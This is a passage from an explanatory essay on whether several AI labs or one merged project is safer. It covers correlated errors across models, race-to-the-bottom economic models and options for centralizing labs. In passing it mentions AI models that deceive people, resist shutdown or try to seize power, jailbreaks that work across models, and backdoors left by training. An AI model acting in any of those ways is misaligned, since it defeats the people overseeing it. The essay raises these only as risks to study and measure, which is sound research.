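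All of these entries are judgments, and Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory. The table also doesn't show how strongly the methods' failures are correlated, because it doesn't estimate how likely each failure condition is. Two methods that share one likely condition can fail together more often than two that share five unlikely ones.

### Separate programmers, similar mistakes

Software engineers faced a similar problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer wins. The method relies on separate teams making different mistakes. Airbus used two separately written programs to control the slats and flaps of its A310 airliner.

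Knight and Leveson published the best-known test of this assumption in 1986, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote a program that decided, from simulated radar data, whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before the researchers ran it on a million more.

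The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million tests, at least two programs failed together, about ten times the 126 or so expected if their failures were independent. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

About half of the faults involved two or more programs. For example, four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because of rounding. The students' background does not seem to explain the pattern, since all the shared faults the researchers had analyzed involved programs from both universities.

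Knight and Leveson suggested that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, and that testing may catch unusual mistakes more easily than common ones, so the faults that remain are disproportionately shared. Both explanations could apply to AI labs. If the labs run similar safety tests, each will fix the flaws those tests reveal, and the flaws that survive may be the ones all the tests miss.

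The experiment used one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and some supporters of N-version programming criticized it. Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had described their work inaccurately. Knight and Leveson had never claimed that extra versions were useless, only that the benefit could be smaller than the theory predicted. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people are experimenting with multiple versions again because AI has made programs cheap to write. But if one model writes every version, the versions could share even more faults than the students' programs did.

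### Do rival models make the same mistakes?

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found a lot of overlap in AI models' errors. The researchers used multiple-choice results from two public leaderboards, one from Stanford with 71 models and 14,042 questions, and one from the company Hugging Face with 349 models and 12,032 questions. For each pair of models, they counted how often both chose the same wrong answer on the questions that both got wrong.

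On the Stanford leaderboard, this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% if the models had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's, the figures were 42% and 13%. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that random guessing is a low baseline, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others.

On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement between models by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic architecture raised it by about 8. But more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend when it compared models from different developers, using a set of 130. If the trend has continued, today's frontier models may be more alike than the models studied, most of which date from 2024 or earlier.

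Similar errors make it harder for one model to check another. When Kim and colleagues used a model to grade others, it overrated weaker models because it marked a wrong answer as correct whenever it had made the same mistake. A lab that asks a rival's model to look for flaws in its own may therefore get a less independent check than it expects.

AI models' forecasting errors can also be correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate probabilities for 568 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus whose answers were already known. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, and 0.78 after Spiro removed the questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training. Spiro puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

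The 0.77 probably overstates how much the models have in common. An error here is the difference between a forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 or 0, so the same unpredictable outcome enters every forecaster's error. Suppose two forecasters know nothing about the events and give each one a probability near 50%, varying at random by about 10 points. If half the events happen, their errors have a correlation of about 0.96, even though the forecasters have only a lack of information in common.

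Taken at face value, an error correlation of 0.77 would leave little reason to average the three models. By the variance formula for portfolios, *N* forecasters whose errors have correlation *ρ* are worth *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*) independent ones, which is about 1.2 for these three. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) finds that shared errors also limit the benefit of averaging when small models make rough numerical estimates.

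### Are the questions just hard?

Two models with nothing unusual in common can still make many of the same mistakes, because some questions are harder than others. Suppose each model answers 80% of questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 4% of questions. Now suppose half the questions are easy and both models always get them right, while each model gets 40% of the hard half wrong, independently of the other. Both are then wrong on 8% of all questions, and their errors have a correlation of 0.25.

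Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, applied this idea to data from the same two leaderboards. They estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, predicted how often each model should be right, and looked for any remaining correlation. Most of the apparent similarity shrank greatly, and some became slightly negative. They also proved that a flexible enough account of the questions can make any pattern of shared errors look independent.

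But this correction can also hide real similarity, because a blind spot shared by every model in a comparison just makes the affected questions look difficult. When Jo and colleagues analyzed only OpenAI's models, which probably share much of their design and training, the leftover correlation nearly vanished. It reappeared when the analysis included models from other developers. In the more varied Hugging Face data, models still clustered more by origin than by their strengths in different subjects, which suggests that some of the similarity is real.

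Whether to subtract difficulty depends on the purpose. An estimate of how often two labs will both fail should include it, because in the example above both models are wrong on 8% of questions. Knight and Leveson likewise said of their programs that, in operation, it does not matter why they fail on the same input. If aligning very capable AI is hard, that difficulty is a common cause and could make labs fail even if they share no staff, data or methods.

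Making joint failures rarer requires knowing their cause. A lab can avoid a flaw in a popular training method by using another method. But if labs fail because the problem itself is hard, another developer may do no better, and slowing down or doing more research could help more than adding labs.

### Where the similarity comes from

Shared data is the most obvious source. Developers train their models on much of the same public internet, so a misconception that is common online can end up in all of them. Spiro found some evidence of this. Before ChatGPT was released, human forecasters were overconfident about roughly the same subjects as the models later were (a correlation of 0.87). The comparison covered only five subjects, though, so the match could be a coincidence.

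*Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) examines when models trained on the same dataset can avoid failing together. This depends on where their errors come from. Some errors come from chance events in training, such as random starting values. In that case, running the training again can produce a model with different errors, and under certain conditions the probability that every model fails falls quickly as the number of runs grows.

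Other errors come from gaps in the data. If a dataset has no example of some rare case, every model trained on it may fail on that case. Retraining on the same data cannot fill the gap, even if separate labs do it. A dataset just large enough to contain one example on average has about a 37% chance of containing none. Reducing that chance to 1% takes nearly five times as much independent data, and reducing it to one in a million takes about 14 times as much. AI safety may have a gap of this kind, because nobody has examples of how AI systems far more capable than people behave.

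Models can also descend from the same base model, or learn from each other's outputs through distillation. Outsiders cannot always tell when this has happened. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and a model from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed, but the researchers knew of no public statement linking the two.

Similar training after the base model is finished may add to the effect. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) tested small open models on questions about common misconceptions. Errors had a correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model and 0.40 between models from different families. For the model Tulu 3, training on answers that raters had preferred raised the correlation between copies from 0.56 to 0.80 in a smaller version and from 0.47 to 0.75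 in a larger one.

The Tulu experiment used copies of a single model, so it shows that preference training makes a model's errors more consistent. It did not test whether such training also makes different companies' models more alike, although this would be plausible if their raters preferred the same kinds of answers. It also used only 50 questions at a time.

Models from different companies tend to express similar values. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) showed 15,000 people in five countries several possible answers to everyday requests. The answers differed in whether they favored religious and traditional values or secular ones, and whether they put security or self-expression first. People's preferences varied widely within every country. But when 21 leading models answered the same requests in English, nearly all leaned toward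 secular values and self-expression, and their answers covered only 41% of people's preferences.

This kind of similarity matters if the catastrophe is a permanently worse future rather than extinction. Several labs could all make their models obedient and safe and still spread the same narrow set of values. Adding more developers may not solve this. Zhang and colleagues got more variety by asking one model for four answers with diverse values than by sampling separate answers from all 21 models. The models could give other answers but seldom did by default.

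People who move between labs, such as the former OpenAI employees who founded Anthropic, may also spread the same assumptions and techniques. Nobody has measured this effect separately from the effects of shared data and training, so its size is unclear. Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same mistakes without talking to each other, so stopping people from moving between labs would not necessarily make the labs' mistakes independent.

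### Why labs might all choose the same method

Monoculture originally meant planting a single crop, which one disease can then wipe out. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, argued that relying on one algorithm can do harm even without such a shock. In their model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can use its own imperfect ranking or a more accurate algorithm that its rival can also use. The firms choose in random order, and each hires the highest-ranked candidate still available.

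If both firms use the algorithm, the second to hire gets the next name on the same list. If they evaluate candidates separately, the second firm brings new information and may notice a good candidate the first overlooked. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, each firm does better by adopting the algorithm whatever its rival does, yet both would be better off if neither adopted it.

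For example, suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1. Each firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm does so 60% of the time. In the Mallows model, a standard model of noisy rankings, the two hires are worth an average total of 4.48 if the firms use their own rankings and 4.47 if both use the algorithm. The loss is tiny, but either firm would do even worse if it alone went back to its own ranking.

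AI labs could have a similar problem. Each might reasonably choose the safety method that looks best, even when the world would be safer if one lab used a slightly worse method that fails under different conditions. The analogy holds only if the second method can help when the first fails, as in the best-shot case. In a weakest-link case, it would be better for every lab to use the most reliable method.

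Raghavan has since become less worried about monoculture in hiring. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reject the common complaint that a shared algorithm shuts more people out of work, because the number of jobs stays the same. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) finds no serious risk to overall welfare in its model of the hiring market.

Hedden and Raghavan accept that several algorithms can provide more information and explore more options than one equally good algorithm. They add that a single system could combine those algorithms and do at least as well, if that is feasible. They also point out that a bias may be easier to find and fix in one shared algorithm than in many. For AI safety, this is an advantage of everyone using the same method, provided that people find its flaws before those flaws cause a catastrophe.

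Accuracy can also matter more than variety. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which firms used language models to rank applicants. The firms got the best applicants when they used the latest model from each of several companies, even though these models were more alike than randomly chosen models. They did worst when they all used the same randomly chosen model.

### Counting labs as separate bets

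The Future of Life Institute's assessment covered nine AI companies, but nine similar labs may offer less protection than two independent ones. Suppose each lab has a 20% risk of failing and one success is enough to protect everyone. If the correlation between failures is 0.4, as Begin and colleagues found for the errors of different model families, the earlier model of shared outcomes gives an 8% chance that all nine labs fail, compared with 4% for two independent labs. In this model, no number of correlated labs is as safe as two independent ones if the correlation is at least as high as each lab's risk of failing.

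But 0.4 is the correlation between wrong answers to questions about misconceptions, and the correlation between catastrophic failures could be very different. It might be lower, because a catastrophe may require more than a flawed model, such as poor security, reckless managers or a rushed release, and labs differ in these respects. Two models that make the same mistakes in chemistry may also have different tendencies to deceive people or resist shutdown.

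The correlation could also be higher. Labs correct many of the failures they see, so the dangerous flaws that remain may be the ones that all their tests miss. A war, a commercial race or a theft by the same hackers could affect several labs at once, and comparing their models' answers would not reveal these risks.

More testing cannot fully settle whether failures are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when programs must be extremely reliable. Two programs that each fail independently once in a million runs would fail together once in a trillion. In 1984, Knight and Leveson needed 15 computers and several months to run one million tests. Computers are now much faster, but a lab still cannot run a trillion realistic tests of whether its AI would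 try to seize power, and the lab might not survive the first failure.

Even so, treating the labs as independent is hard to defend. Knight and Leveson's students made many of the same mistakes while working separately, and rival models often give the same wrong answers. Safety tests could give more relevant evidence than trivia questions. Researchers could measure how often the same jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) works on several companies' models, or whether the same training method leaves backdoors in all of them.

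Knight and Leveson noted that hardware designers study how components could fail together and change the designs to prevent it, rather than relying on chance to make their backups different. The equivalent for AI would be to choose projects partly by how their methods could fail. Judging by Dung and Mai's table, one well-funded project on Scientist AI would add more variety than several new labs that all rely on human feedback.

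## How the number of labs changes speed and safety

A lab with rivals may take more risks than a lab with none because it has more reason to hurry. The first lab to succeed may win most of the profits, but everyone would suffer from a catastrophe, so each lab bears only part of the risk it creates by rushing. A new project can therefore make the existing ones more dangerous, even if the newcomer is no less careful than they are. Economists have modeled this race in several ways and disagree about whether each extra lab makes it worse.

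### An early model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random amount of skill, between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team whose skill minus safety is highest finishes first. Its AI works with a probability equal to that team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, if they don't mind who succeeds, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

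Suppose no team knows how skilled any team is, including itself. Cutting safety a little raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount however many teams there are, but it also makes the team's AI more dangerous if it wins. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win, so it gives this danger less weight. In equilibrium, when no team could do better by changing only its own choice, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *µ*/(*en*), up to a maximum of 1.

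If *µ* and *e* are both 1, the risk of disaster is 50% with two teams, 67% with three and 80% with five. The earlier calculation for a race decided by the first finisher did not include this increase because it held each project's risk at 20%. Reducing hostility, *e*, to 0.5 eliminates the risk with two teams but still leaves a 60% chance of disaster with five.

Information about the teams' skill usually makes this race more dangerous. For two teams with *µ* at 2 and *e* at 1, the risk is zero if neither team knows either team's skill, 33% if each team knows only its own, and 42% if both teams know both. A leading team that knows a rival is close behind cuts its precautions to stay ahead.

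Adding teams usually raises the risk, but it can lower it when teams know only their own skill. In that case, the less skilled teams take the most risks, and with many teams the winner is unlikely to be one of them. If *µ* is 5 and *e* is 0.5, the risk is 3% with two teams and about 1% with five.

### Racing at an expected loss

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that each divide limited resources between speed and safety. Investing in speed raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, while safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI. In the model, when the same total resources are spread over more firms, the firms put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe.

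In the model, a firm can expect to gain from building AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level. Beyond that, it can expect to lose, but the firms race anyway. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a firm gains 100 if it builds AGI first and safely, and loses 100 in a catastrophe, whoever causes it. If AGI has a 40% chance of causing a catastrophe, the firm that builds it can expect to gain 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = 20. If extra competition raises the risk to 60%, the builder can expect to lose 20. But a firm that lets a rival build AGI at the same risk can expect to lose 60, so each firm would still rather be first.

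*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives a similar "suicide region", in which firms deploy AI as fast as they can despite an expected loss. It suggests making firms liable for the harm they do. A firm about to deploy a system cannot tell whether a failure would be very costly or existential, so the threat of paying for the lesser disaster can deter both, even though nobody would be left to sue after an extinction.

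Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but it can make AGI safer when there are fewer firms than Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' critical number and more dangerous when there are more. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors while supporting those that remain, according to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*. Limiting access to computing power might backfire in a market with only two or three labs.

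Adding a project can also reduce the risk if the newcomer has different aims. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some circumstances. It offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more careful. But the project would lose this advantage if its government started treating it as a way to beat another country.

### Why two rivals might be worse than ten

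Polborn, one of the three economists who built that model, had earlier found that extra competitors can make a race safer. In Polborn's *Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (2025), each competitor chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, which helps its owner win, but loosening them beyond some unknown point causes a catastrophe that ruins everyone. This point is the same for all competitors, so the risk depends only on the competitor with the loosest restrictions.

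A competitor that is more careful than the most reckless one gives up some chance of winning without making anyone safer. In equilibrium, all competitors therefore choose the same restrictions, even if some care much less about winning than others. How loose those restrictions are depends on the competitor that most wants to win.

The table gives the risk when winning is worth a tenth as much as avoiding a catastrophe. A competitor that doubles its strength multiplies its odds against each rival by 8 in the moderate contest and by about a billion in the decisive one.

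| Competitors | Risk in a moderate contest | Risk in a decisive contest |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 5 | 4.5% | 32.0% |
| 10 | 2.6% | 21.1% |

A single developer is safest because it has nobody to beat. A second developer starts a race, but further competitors make it less intense, because a small increase in strength is less likely to decide who wins when there are many rivals. Each developer's loss from a catastrophe hardly shrinks as competitors join because, as Polborn points out, death is no less bad for a developer when others die too.

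These are the lowest risks that the labs can sustain. Dropping every restriction is also always an equilibrium, because no lab gains by being the only careful one. The benefit of extra competitors depends on all the labs sharing one danger point. If the labs in the moderate contest behaved the same way but failed independently, as in Scher's urn argument, the chance of at least one failure would be 23% with ten labs, compared with 13% with two.

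### The price of a month's delay

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the race between AI labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab uses 5% of its computing power for safety research, chooses how much to use for making its AI more capable, and serves customers with the rest. At full speed, when labs use 50% for capability research, the takeoff lasts 18 months and has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. The duration and the risk both come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

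Going slower gives safety research more time, and what researchers learn reduces the danger at every later stage. But it also means spending more months with each dangerous system. Gan calls the net benefit the value of a month, *V*, which is how much one more month of delay reduces the cumulative hazard (the monthly danger added up over the whole takeoff). A cumulative hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75% risk corresponds to an *H* of about 1.39.

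If one rule set the pace for every lab, the only cost of delay to the labs would be getting their profits later. Gan puts this cost, the discount rate *r*, at 0.25% a month. The industry should therefore accept another month of delay as long as *V* is at least *r*.

A lab deciding alone faces a different choice. With *N* labs, each is responsible for only 1/*N* of the total hazard, so by slowing down it removes only *V*/*N*. It still pays the full cost of waiting, *r*, and it also becomes less likely to win the commercial prize for leading the market. That second loss is *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*/*N*, where *κ* measures how much an early arrival improves a lab's odds and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs stand to gain. Multiplying both sides by *N* gives Gan's condition for accepting a month's delay:

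*V* ≥ *Nr* + *κ*(*N* − 1)*π*.

The main calibration has three labs, with *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at one half. Arriving a year before a rival multiplies a lab's odds against that rival by about 2.5. The right-hand side is 0.75% for the loss from waiting plus 7.5% for the prize, or about 8.3% a month. A racing lab therefore requires a month's delay to add 33 times as much safety as the industry would require under a common rule.

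| Arrangement | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two racing labs | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five racing labs | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, no prize for speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, delay of at most a year | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

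The threshold for accepting a month's delay rises from 5.0% with two labs to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four, because each lab is responsible for a smaller share of the hazard and has more rivals who could lose the prize to it. The risk is the same with four labs as with five because in both cases the labs devote the maximum of 95% to speed and the remaining 5% to safety.

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months whatever the labs do. Over 69 months it would grow almost 3,000-fold, so by the end even the common rule's 0.06% would be more than all the computing power a lab had at the start. This growth also makes moderate restraint less effective, so halving the research share from 50% to 25% delays the end of the takeoff by only about four months.

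These figures leave out the danger in Scher's urn argument. Gan assumes that, at any given pace, the industry's total hazard is the same for two labs as for five, so the extra risk comes only from racing. In another version, each lab adds a fixed amount of hazard. Labs may then slow down as others join, because each still adds the same hazard but has a smaller chance of winning the prize. But in Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rises with each added lab.

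Both the prize and the shared danger contribute to the race. Removing the prize first closes 91% of the gap in risk between three racing labs and the common rule, but removing it after removing the shared danger closes only 39%. The two forces multiply each other because a lab that counts only a third of its hazard weighs every private gain from speed three times as heavily against that hazard.

A lower starting risk shrinks the gap but does not remove it. If full speed carries a 25% chance of catastrophe, the risk is 25% with three racing labs and 3.8% under the common rule. To accept a month's delay, a racing lab then needs it to add 6.9 times as much safety as the industry would need.

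### Safer methods and a faster race

Racing can also offset part of the benefit of safety research. With three racing labs, requiring each to devote 25% of its computing power to safety, up from 5%, lowers the risk from 75% to 54%. But the labs also increase the share they devote to capability research from 50% to 75%, the most the requirement allows. Under a common rule on pace, the same safety share would lower the risk to about 4%.

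Labs respond similarly if safety research becomes more productive. If they learn 25% more from each month of it, the risk would fall from 75% to 63% at an unchanged pace, but it falls only to 66% because the labs speed up. This is a reason for caution about the voluntary White House accord of September 2026, which provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed. In Gan's model, the audits can lower the risk but do not slow the race.

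### One lab slowing down alone

If only one of the three labs adopts the common rule's pace, the other two reduce capability research from 50% to 35%. The risk drops from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound all three. Milder restraint does little better. If one lab alone cuts its capability research to 10%, it achieves 30% of the risk reduction that all three would achieve by doing the same.

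In the model, when one lab slows down a little, its rivals slow down too only if the prize for winning is large enough. The prize must be worth more than *N*(*N* − 2) times the value each lab keeps even if it loses, as long as no catastrophe occurs, where *N* is the number of labs. This is always true with two labs. With three, the prize must be worth more than three times this value, and with five, more than 15 times. If the prize is smaller than this, the rivals speed up.

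Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic because in their model, when a firm credibly commits to moving cautiously, its competitors also slow down. Gan's result suggests that such a commitment works best when there are few labs. A non-binding promise would not last in Gan's model, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. As Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago News, this may be one reason racing companies also ask for regulation. A rule that also binds their rivals lets them be careful without falling behind.

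### Publishing every discovery

Gan also found that open source, which normally speeds up research by spreading discoveries, could slow labs to the same pace as a common rule. If every lab immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, all the labs would be equally advanced, and working faster would no longer help any of them win the prize.

Publication would also make each lab take the whole danger into account. When a lab has its own frontier, working faster brings its arrival forward by the full time saved but raises the industry's hazard by only a third as much as if all three labs had sped up. On a shared frontier, one lab's extra work brings everyone's arrival forward by only a third as much, and the hazard again rises by a third as much. Because the benefit and the danger shrink in the same proportion, the lab accepts a month's delay whenever *V* is at least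 *r*, as under the common rule.

In practice, labs would find it hard to meet these conditions. They could keep their most valuable research private, or publish it late. In Gan's main calibration, even a three-month lead, like the one that proprietary models have over open-weight ones, improves a lab's odds against each rival by about 25%. Releasing a finished model also reveals less than publishing the research behind it. Gan adds that foreign labs, which the paper's model does not include, could read the same publications.

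The model covers accidents and loss of control but not deliberate misuse, which open publication could make easier. A shared frontier could also make the labs' systems more alike, so that one hidden flaw affected them all. This similarity does no extra harm in Gan's model, because a catastrophe at any lab ruins everyone anyway, but it would matter a great deal if a lab with a different method could rescue the others.

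### When rivals restrain themselves

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slowing AI development so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of several rival companies voiced support. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) ask when two firms would slow down out of self-interest, without a government forcing them.

In the model, the firms can change speed at any time, while safety advances steadily at a fraction *g* of the firms' top speed. There is no danger while the more advanced firm stays at or below the level safety has reached. If it goes past that level, a disaster can strike at any moment and end both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at a rate *α* as its own AI improves and shrink at a lower rate *β* as its rival's AI improves.

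If both firms keep pace with safety instead of racing, they give up profit growth of (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*). A firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing gives up more, (1 − *g*)*α*, because the rival's progress still hurts it. The outcome depends on whether the hazard, the rate of disasters when both firms race, is above or below each of these amounts. With *α* at 2, *β* at 1 and *g* at one half, the two thresholds are 0.5 and 1.

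| Hazard when both firms race | What the firms can sustain |
|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Racing, but not a permanent safe pace |
| From 0.5 to 1 | Either racing or a safe pace |
| Above 1 | A safe pace, but not a race at top speed whatever happens |

In the middle range, both firms prefer the safe pace, and they can keep to it if each expects that the other would start racing as soon as it did. But if each expects the other to race regardless, both race. Faster safety progress makes restraint easier. If safety advances at 90% of top speed, the thresholds fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

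Danger therefore has the opposite effect from the one in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, where firms race even if the catastrophe would be existential. Those firms compete for a decisive advantage, while the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep earning profits and respond to each other's moves. Even when the hazard is low, firms that race forever will eventually cause a disaster, but they care too little about the distant future to stop.

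Restraint is harder to sustain if firms hide their best systems. Fudenberg and Koh consider a fixed delay between developing a model and deploying it, during which the rival cannot see it. In the middle range, a long enough delay can make cheating worthwhile, because the cheater builds a large lead before its rival reacts. Armstrong and colleagues found that information made the race in their model more dangerous, but their teams chose a safety level only once, so no team could punish another for cutting corners. Labs make such decisions repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's case for openness about unreleased models is more relevant to them.

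Still, the model has only two firms, and both know how far safety has advanced and how dangerous it is to go beyond it. Labs that underestimated the danger could race when they would have held back had they known the true risk. With more firms, any one could exceed the safe pace, and each would have more competitors to watch.

### What the numbers can support

None of these models measures how real labs behave. Gan chose *κ* so that three labs would spend 50% of their computing power on capability research, which fixes their risk at 75%, so the model is not evidence that three labs would race this hard or that the risk is this high. It calculates how strong the prize must be to produce such a race, and what would then happen with a different number of labs or a common rule.

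The results depend heavily on the inputs. Gan cites surveys in which the median AI researcher puts the risk at 5–10%. If the risk is below about 12%, no value of *κ* makes three labs choose the assumed 50%, because the shared danger and what they lose by waiting already make them go faster. No value works for a takeoff shorter than about 13 months either. If *κ* stays at its original value, the labs still race in a short takeoff, and a common rule still greatly reduces the risk. The direction of the result is therefore more reliable than the exact percentages.

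Gan's common rule maximizes the labs' combined profits, which may not be best for the public. It leaves out public losses such as years of waiting for better medicines, and any harm from a catastrophe beyond the labs' own losses. Gan also has each lab choose a single research share for the whole takeoff, but places three-quarters of the danger in the second half, measured by capability. A real rule could allow faster progress at first and become stricter later.

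The most important assumption for choosing between one strategy and several is that a catastrophe at any lab ruins every lab. In this weakest-link case, a lab with an unusual safety method has no value as a backup. Gan's figures show how competition can increase the danger, but they cannot show whether an independent second attempt would be worth that increase.

The earlier model of two independent labs gives a rough answer. Suppose a lone lab has a 20% risk of failing, and adding a second lab would start a race that raises the risk at both. The table shows how high the risk at each lab can rise before the pair becomes more dangerous than the lone lab.

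| Probability that one success protects everyone | Highest acceptable risk at each of two labs |
|---|---|
| 50% | 20% |
| 60% | 24% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 90% | 39% |
| 100% | 45% |

Someone who is 80% confident in the best-shot case, where one success protects everyone, should therefore prefer one lab if racing would raise each lab's risk from 20% to 40%, but two labs if the risk would rise only to 25%. If the two labs tend to fail together, less racing is enough to make one lab the safer choice. Even if one success is certain to protect everyone, a correlation of 0.5 between failures lowers the highest risk per lab at which two labs are still as safe as one to 31%, from 45% when failures are independent.

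### Different methods at a common pace

The number of labs and the variety of their methods are separate choices. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) keeps the number of firms at two and varies how closely their technologies' risks are correlated. Each firm can release its AI immediately or after testing it. The firm that releases first keeps most of the market if its technology turns out to be safe.

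Suppose each technology has a 55% chance of being unsafe, an unsafe release costs its owner as much as a safe one earns in each period, and the early firm keeps 90% of the market. If tests are perfect, the two firms do best collectively when both wait. With independent risks, they can both end up waiting if each expects the other to. Once the correlation between the risks exceeds about 0.19, each firm rushes regardless of what the other does. A higher correlation makes it more likely that a firm with a safe product will face a rival that also has one, so an early lead becomes more valuable.

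Similar technologies can also have the opposite effect. If tests are poor, each firm may wait for the other to release its AI and reveal whether both are safe. Neither then goes ahead, even when an early trial would benefit them both. But Choi and colleagues assume a firm can withdraw an unsafe product before it does further harm, so their results cannot justify a trial that might end in extinction. They recommend giving academic researchers more computing power and data, partly to encourage different approaches.

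A common rule would let labs keep this variety without the race. In Gan's model, the condition for the common pace is *V* ≥ *r*, which doesn't depend on the number of labs. Three labs could follow the same limit on capability research while one relied on human feedback, another on debate and a third on Scientist AI. If their failures were independent, each would still add a chance of disaster in the weakest-link case. But the slower pace would give them more time to compare methods and copy the one that worked, and a lab with a slow but safe method would be less likely to fall behind.

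Governments would have to monitor compliance with such a rule closely. When every lab obeys, their relative positions stay the same, so a lab can still improve its chance of winning the prize by secretly speeding up. Requiring every lab to use one approved safety method would expose them all to any flaw in that method, whereas a limit on capability research would leave them free to use different methods.

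## Merging labs into one project or keeping several

Some AI governance plans would go further than a common rule and merge the leading labs. This would end the race between them but give one organization control of the most capable AI in its country. There are four main options.

| Option | Who trains the most capable models | Who can halt the training |
|---|---|---|
| Open competition | Any company that can afford it | Each company, for its own models |
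| Regulated group of labs | A few companies under common rules | Each company, or the regulator |
| National project | One project under one government | The project's managers or that government |
| International project | One project under several governments | The member governments, by rules they agree on |

The United States is somewhere between open competition and a regulated group. In *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, VandeHei (2026) reported that the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's main code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew. The administration has rejected or pulled back several of them.

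In their post for Forethought, Hadshar and Davidson use "centralization" to mean either merging all the AGI projects or shutting down all but the leading one. Either would need a lot of government involvement and might amount to nationalization. "Western" in their title mostly means American, because they assume AGI will arrive too soon for developers outside the United States and China to catch up.

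Only pre-training would have to be centralized, so one project could pre-train and safety-test the most capable models, then share slightly weaker ones with many private companies to adapt and sell. This would spread income and influence more widely than a full monopoly would. But it would add little technical variety, because every product could inherit a hidden flaw in the shared base model.

### Racing at home and abroad

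A single Western project would have no Western rival to beat. Hadshar and Davidson expect this advantage to be smaller than it seems, because regulation could also slow several labs, and teams inside one project might still race each other. Rivalry can also improve safety. Labs have reasons to look for flaws in competitors' systems, publish safety research that makes them look responsible, and build safer products if customers can tell the difference. Scher replied that no such race to the top on safety had happened in the previous year.

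A merger's effect on the American lead over China is harder to predict. Pooling the labs' computing power could increase the lead, which would leave more time to slow down at the most dangerous stage. But China might merge its own labs in response, perhaps more efficiently. It might also try harder to steal American models, or blockade Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. Bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas could also slow the American project.

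Suppose American labs would reach AGI in 24 months and Chinese labs in 31, and merging the American labs would cut their time to 20 months. If China's timeline stays the same, the American lead grows from seven months to 11. If China also merges its labs and reaches AGI in 25 months, the lead shrinks to five months, and everyone has less time to prepare.

Hadshar and Davidson admit that China might not speed up this much, for example because it has too few chips. This is plausible, given China's small share of the world's AI computing capacity. But China's chips are spread over dozens of developers, so it might gain more than the United States from pooling them.

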